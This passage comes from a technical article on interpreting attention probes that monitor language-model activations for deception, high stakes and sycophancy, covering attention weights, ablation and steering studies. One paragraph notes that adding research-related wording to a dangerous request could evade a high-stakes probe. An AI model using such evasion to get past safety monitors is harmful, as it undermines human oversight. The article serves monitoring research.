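| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
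| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Classifier trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, while the alternative weights were usually much worse. This suggests that the original attention layers had found informative words, even though other weights could support the same predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the LSTM computed its weights from the whole text, so they could have passed some context to the small network.

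The alternative classifiers in this experiment were also more extreme than the best-performing ones. On the diabetes task, the alternative classifier had an F1 score of only 0.690, so its performance had already dropped before its weights were tried elsewhere.

The two sides disagreed partly about what an explanation should do. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output, while a plausible one is convincing to people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either quality without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results did not rule out attention as a source of plausible explanations, but should discourage people from treating it as the only faithful explanation.

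### Removing positions in order

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, a narrower question that is closer to the one for probes. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their tasks had five or ten classes.

Removing the top-weighted item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but often not by much. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same after either removal, perhaps because several sentences each contained enough evidence.

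They then removed items one by one until the decision changed, comparing four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient measures how the probability of the predicted class responds to a change in an item's attention weight. In every model with an encoder, which mixes context into the vectors before pooling, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, but the product order often did better than both.

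In a single-head probe, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is the token's value score times a factor shared by all tokens. Ranking tokens by the product of weight and gradient therefore ranks them by their contributions, with the largest first for a positive decision and the most negative first for a negative decision.

Removing the positions with the largest adjusted contributions $c_j$ first reverses an alarm with the fewest removals. Rescaling the weights after a removal divides the remaining contributions by a positive number, which cannot change the sign of their sum. Serrano and Smith could not search every subset of items to find the smallest one that changed a decision, but for a probe with one linear head, sorting the positions by $c_j$ finds it.

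In the three-token example, removing token 2 alone reverses the decision. Removing tokens in order of weight would start with tokens 1 and 3 and raise the output to 6.

### What carries over to a frozen model

An attention probe processes each activation separately, as the simpler networks in these studies process each word, so the poor results for recurrent networks aren't evidence against using contributions to explain which activations determined a probe's score. But a language model, like a recurrent network, mixes context into its activations, and it does so through many layers. The recurrent results are therefore a reason not to assume that the word at a highlighted position determined the score.

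Freezing the model changes how we should interpret the weights. When an LSTM and its attention layer train together, the LSTM can learn to move evidence to positions that the attention layer gives high weight. A frozen model cannot adapt to the probe, so the probe has to use evidence at the positions where the model already put it.

The learned weights don't show every position that contains information about the label. If two positions contain the same evidence, a head can put nearly all its weight on one of them. A researcher can check for this by removing the highest-weighted positions and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe does just as well, the remaining positions also contained the information.

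One could also easily train a probe to match another probe's outputs while using different attention weights, because the activations are fixed and a single head has only two vectors. Apparently no one has published this test for attention probes. It would show whether different attention weights can still produce the same outputs when one query has to work for every text.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later proposals for improving attention weights or going beyond them, including one by Kobayashi and co-workers that accounts for the size of the vectors being weighted. In a probe with one output, each of these vectors reduces to a single number, the value score, so this correction gives the size of each position's contribution. *Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who question why researchers should study attention as an explanation when other importance measures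 exist. This objection matters less for a single linear head, because no other method is needed to get the exact contributions.

### How spread out the weights are

EleutherAI measured how widely its attention probes spread their weights, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ if all $n$ tokens have equal weight. EleutherAI compared each head's entropy with the entropy of uniform weights over a text of the same length. The earlier weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.92, compared with 1.39 for uniform weights, a ratio of 0.66.

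The ratio generally rose with the number of heads and varied strongly between datasets. More heads thus tended to make the weights harder to read, although they also tended to improve accuracy. The reason for the rise is unclear. EleutherAI initializes every query at zero, which makes the initial ratio 1, and training may move each query less far from zero when there are several heads.

Averaging over heads can also hide a focused head. If one head of eight has a ratio of 0.2 and the others have ratios of 1, the average is 0.9. The ratio depends on text length, which complicates comparisons between datasets. A head that divides its weight equally among ten tokens has a ratio of 0.5 in a 100-token text and 0.33 in a 1,000-token text.

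Low attention entropy shows only that a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. Those tokens may have value scores near zero, or the head may have learned a shortcut.

### Displays of individual tokens

EleutherAI also published the texts that most strongly activated its single-head probes, along with their attention patterns, which it describes as "sometimes illuminating". Its example is the gender-related words in Bias in Bios, a dataset that records both gender and occupation. Words such as "she" are proper evidence if the probe predicts gender but a questionable shortcut if it predicts occupation, and the post doesn't specify which label was used.

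McKenzie and colleagues show query and value scores side by side, which is much more informative than showing attention weights alone. In a text about money laundering, "money" and "launder" score high on both, and the probe correctly classifies the text as high-stakes. In another example, "jammer" has a high value score, but the highest query scores are on "research" and "purposes". Those words have lower value scores, so the probe classifies the text as low-stakes.

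A heatmap of weights would show only that the probe gave high weight to the research purpose. The value scores also show that "jammer" was scored as a sign of high stakes but given too little weight. The example suggests that a user could evade the probe by adding words about research to a dangerous request. McKenzie and colleagues found a related failure with prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

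The display shows scores before the softmax, so it can understate how concentrated the weights are. Plotting the contributions would directly show the combined effect of both scores.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the sycophantic and candid replies differ only in the final answer, so the learned weights can be checked against a known location. In the one example shown, the probe put 0.38 of its weight on the answer token. Equal weighting across a reply of about a dozen tokens would give each token 0.08, so the probe had learned to favour the answer token, although most of its weight went to other tokens.

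The figure of 0.38 is an average over three training runs, and the display doesn't show how much the weight varied between them. The weight could have been 0.38 in every run, or 0.94 in one run and 0.10 in the other two.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well attention probes agree across random starting values, or how well their weights match passages marked by people. Kramár and colleagues could run both tests, because they trained 100 probes per design and know where they inserted the harmful request in each long prompt. They could measure the share of attention each probe gives to that request and compare the probes with one another. A close match between the weights and human markings would support the conclusion about where information lies, but it could also arise because the probes respond to suspicious words.

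### A weighted position is not a weighted word

Activations carry information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on a comma may reflect the clause before it, as in the sentiment results of Tigges and colleagues. A heatmap that highlights the comma correctly shows which position the probe used, but a reader who looks only at the comma will learn little about the text.

Serrano and Smith compared encoders with different amounts of this mixing. Their recurrent models, which mix information across the whole text, often kept their decisions after losing a large share of the attended items. Models that mixed in only a few neighbouring words changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and models with no mixing changed after the fewest. The recurrent networks had apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

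Removing a position from the pool therefore tests something different from deleting the word at that position and rerunning the language model. Suppose the word "emergency" and three later tokens have equal weights and value scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the bias is −0.5. Suppose also that the later tokens would each score 0 if they did not follow "emergency".

| Test | Average value score | Score with bias |
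|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Remove the word's position from the pool | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Delete the word and rerun the model | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Removing the position has little effect because later activations still carry information from the word. Deleting the word removes its influence everywhere and reverses the decision. Removing a position requires only the stored weights and value scores, while deleting a word requires a new pass through the language model.

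McKenzie and colleagues used deletion to diagnose a false alarm. A user admitted to collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asked whether this was very wrong, and the probe rated the message high-stakes. When the researchers deleted "emergency" and ran the model again, the probe rated the message low-stakes. The deletion showed that the word was necessary for the alarm in this text, whereas a heatmap could only have suggested it.

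Deletion has limits too. Removing a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence or change the meaning of the rest, and the odd wording may itself change the probe's score. If several words independently signal danger, deleting any one of them may have no effect. Replacing a word with a neutral one and deleting words in groups can reduce these problems.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) tests attention over the sentences of legal cases by removing the highest-weighted sentences and observing how the predictions change. Such changes support the weights as an explanation only if they are larger than the changes from removing other sentences of similar length.

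### Steering with a probe's direction

Even a perfect account of the probe's decision wouldn't show that the language model uses the same information. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the model's activations and observe its behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* does this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding the value vectors of attention probes to the activations. It compares these vectors with directions from a mean-pooled logistic regression and from the difference between the two classes' average activations.

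The study scales each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation across the gap between the two classes. It then asks the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour in question and measures the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", written $D$ here. The effect of steering is

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without behaviour}}}{D_{\text{with behaviour}} - D_{\text{without behaviour}}}$$

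An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model's answers about steered transcripts without the behaviour match its answers about transcripts with it. Effects above 1 overshoot that match. The table gives the effects at a coefficient of 2.

| Transcripts | Difference of means | Attention probe | Mean logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same kind as the training texts | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
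| Deception: Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| High stakes: Anthropic chat transcripts | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The attention-probe direction came second in each of these cases but did best on sycophancy. On the arithmetic texts, its effect rose steadily from −1.28 to 0.77 as the coefficient rose from −2 to 2, while the effect of mean logistic regression stayed within 0.07 of zero. The difference of means gave erratic results, with an effect of −0.92 at a coefficient of 1.

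The study suggests that the attention probe had an advantage on sycophancy because it concentrated on the answer token, while both other directions came from averages over the whole reply. This explanation, if correct, would be evidence that the learned weights had found a useful position. But the study did not steer with a last-token direction, which might have had the same advantage. Differences in how the researchers trained the two probes may also have contributed to the attention probe's advantage.

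Steering changed the model's answers about a transcript much more than it changed the model's own behaviour. The researchers had the steered model write replies and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the behaviour in them from 1 to 10. On the Roleplaying texts, no direction moved the ratings more than 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7. On the chat transcripts, the highest average rating was 2.38, compared with 1.67 without steering. Each average covers only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human judgements.

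These experiments test the value vector, not the attention weights. Steering adds the same vector to every token of the transcript, which shifts all query scores at that layer equally and so leaves the weights there unchanged. The experiments therefore can't show that the model uses the positions the probe highlights.

Steering experiments do not always test the probe that detected the behaviour. For high stakes and sycophancy, detection used layers 20 and 19 respectively, while steering used layers 6 to 10, with a newly trained attention head at each layer. Successful steering shows that adding a related direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally uses that direction, let alone the detection probe's query.

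### What happens when researchers remove a direction

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information a probe reads by removing that information. The usual method subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, runs the rest of the model and measures how much performance drops. A large drop supposedly shows that the model needed the information, while no drop supposedly shows that it didn't.

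*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows if the information survives elsewhere in the activation. Suppose an activation stores the same fact $y$ in two coordinates, $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe can read the fact perfectly from the second coordinate. The model also fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, even though the fact is still available. If they use the second, its behavior doesn't change, even though it needs the fact.

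The experiments used small sequence models and pretrained models with up to 410 million parameters, on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. In one Transformer, removing a probe's direction reduced the model's task accuracy by close to a third, but the probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after retraining on the ablated activations.

Jiang instead removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Since removing many directions can do damage by itself, he compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Some representations that had seemed irrelevant when he removed a single direction turned out to matter a lot.

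These tests used ordinary linear probes, so researchers would have to repeat them with attention probes. Removing only the value vector's direction would have the same weakness. Removing the query direction would set every query score to zero and weight all tokens equally, which would show how the old probe fails but not what the model depends on. A stricter test would retrain the whole attention probe after each removal, because the same information might be recoverable from other positions with a new query.

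Even when removal does damage the model, the best layer for detection may not be the one where the information matters most. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where removing a single direction did the most damage. The steering study found a similar gap for high stakes and sycophancy, though it chose its steering layers using the difference of means. A probe that scores well at a late layer may therefore be detecting the result of an earlier computation.
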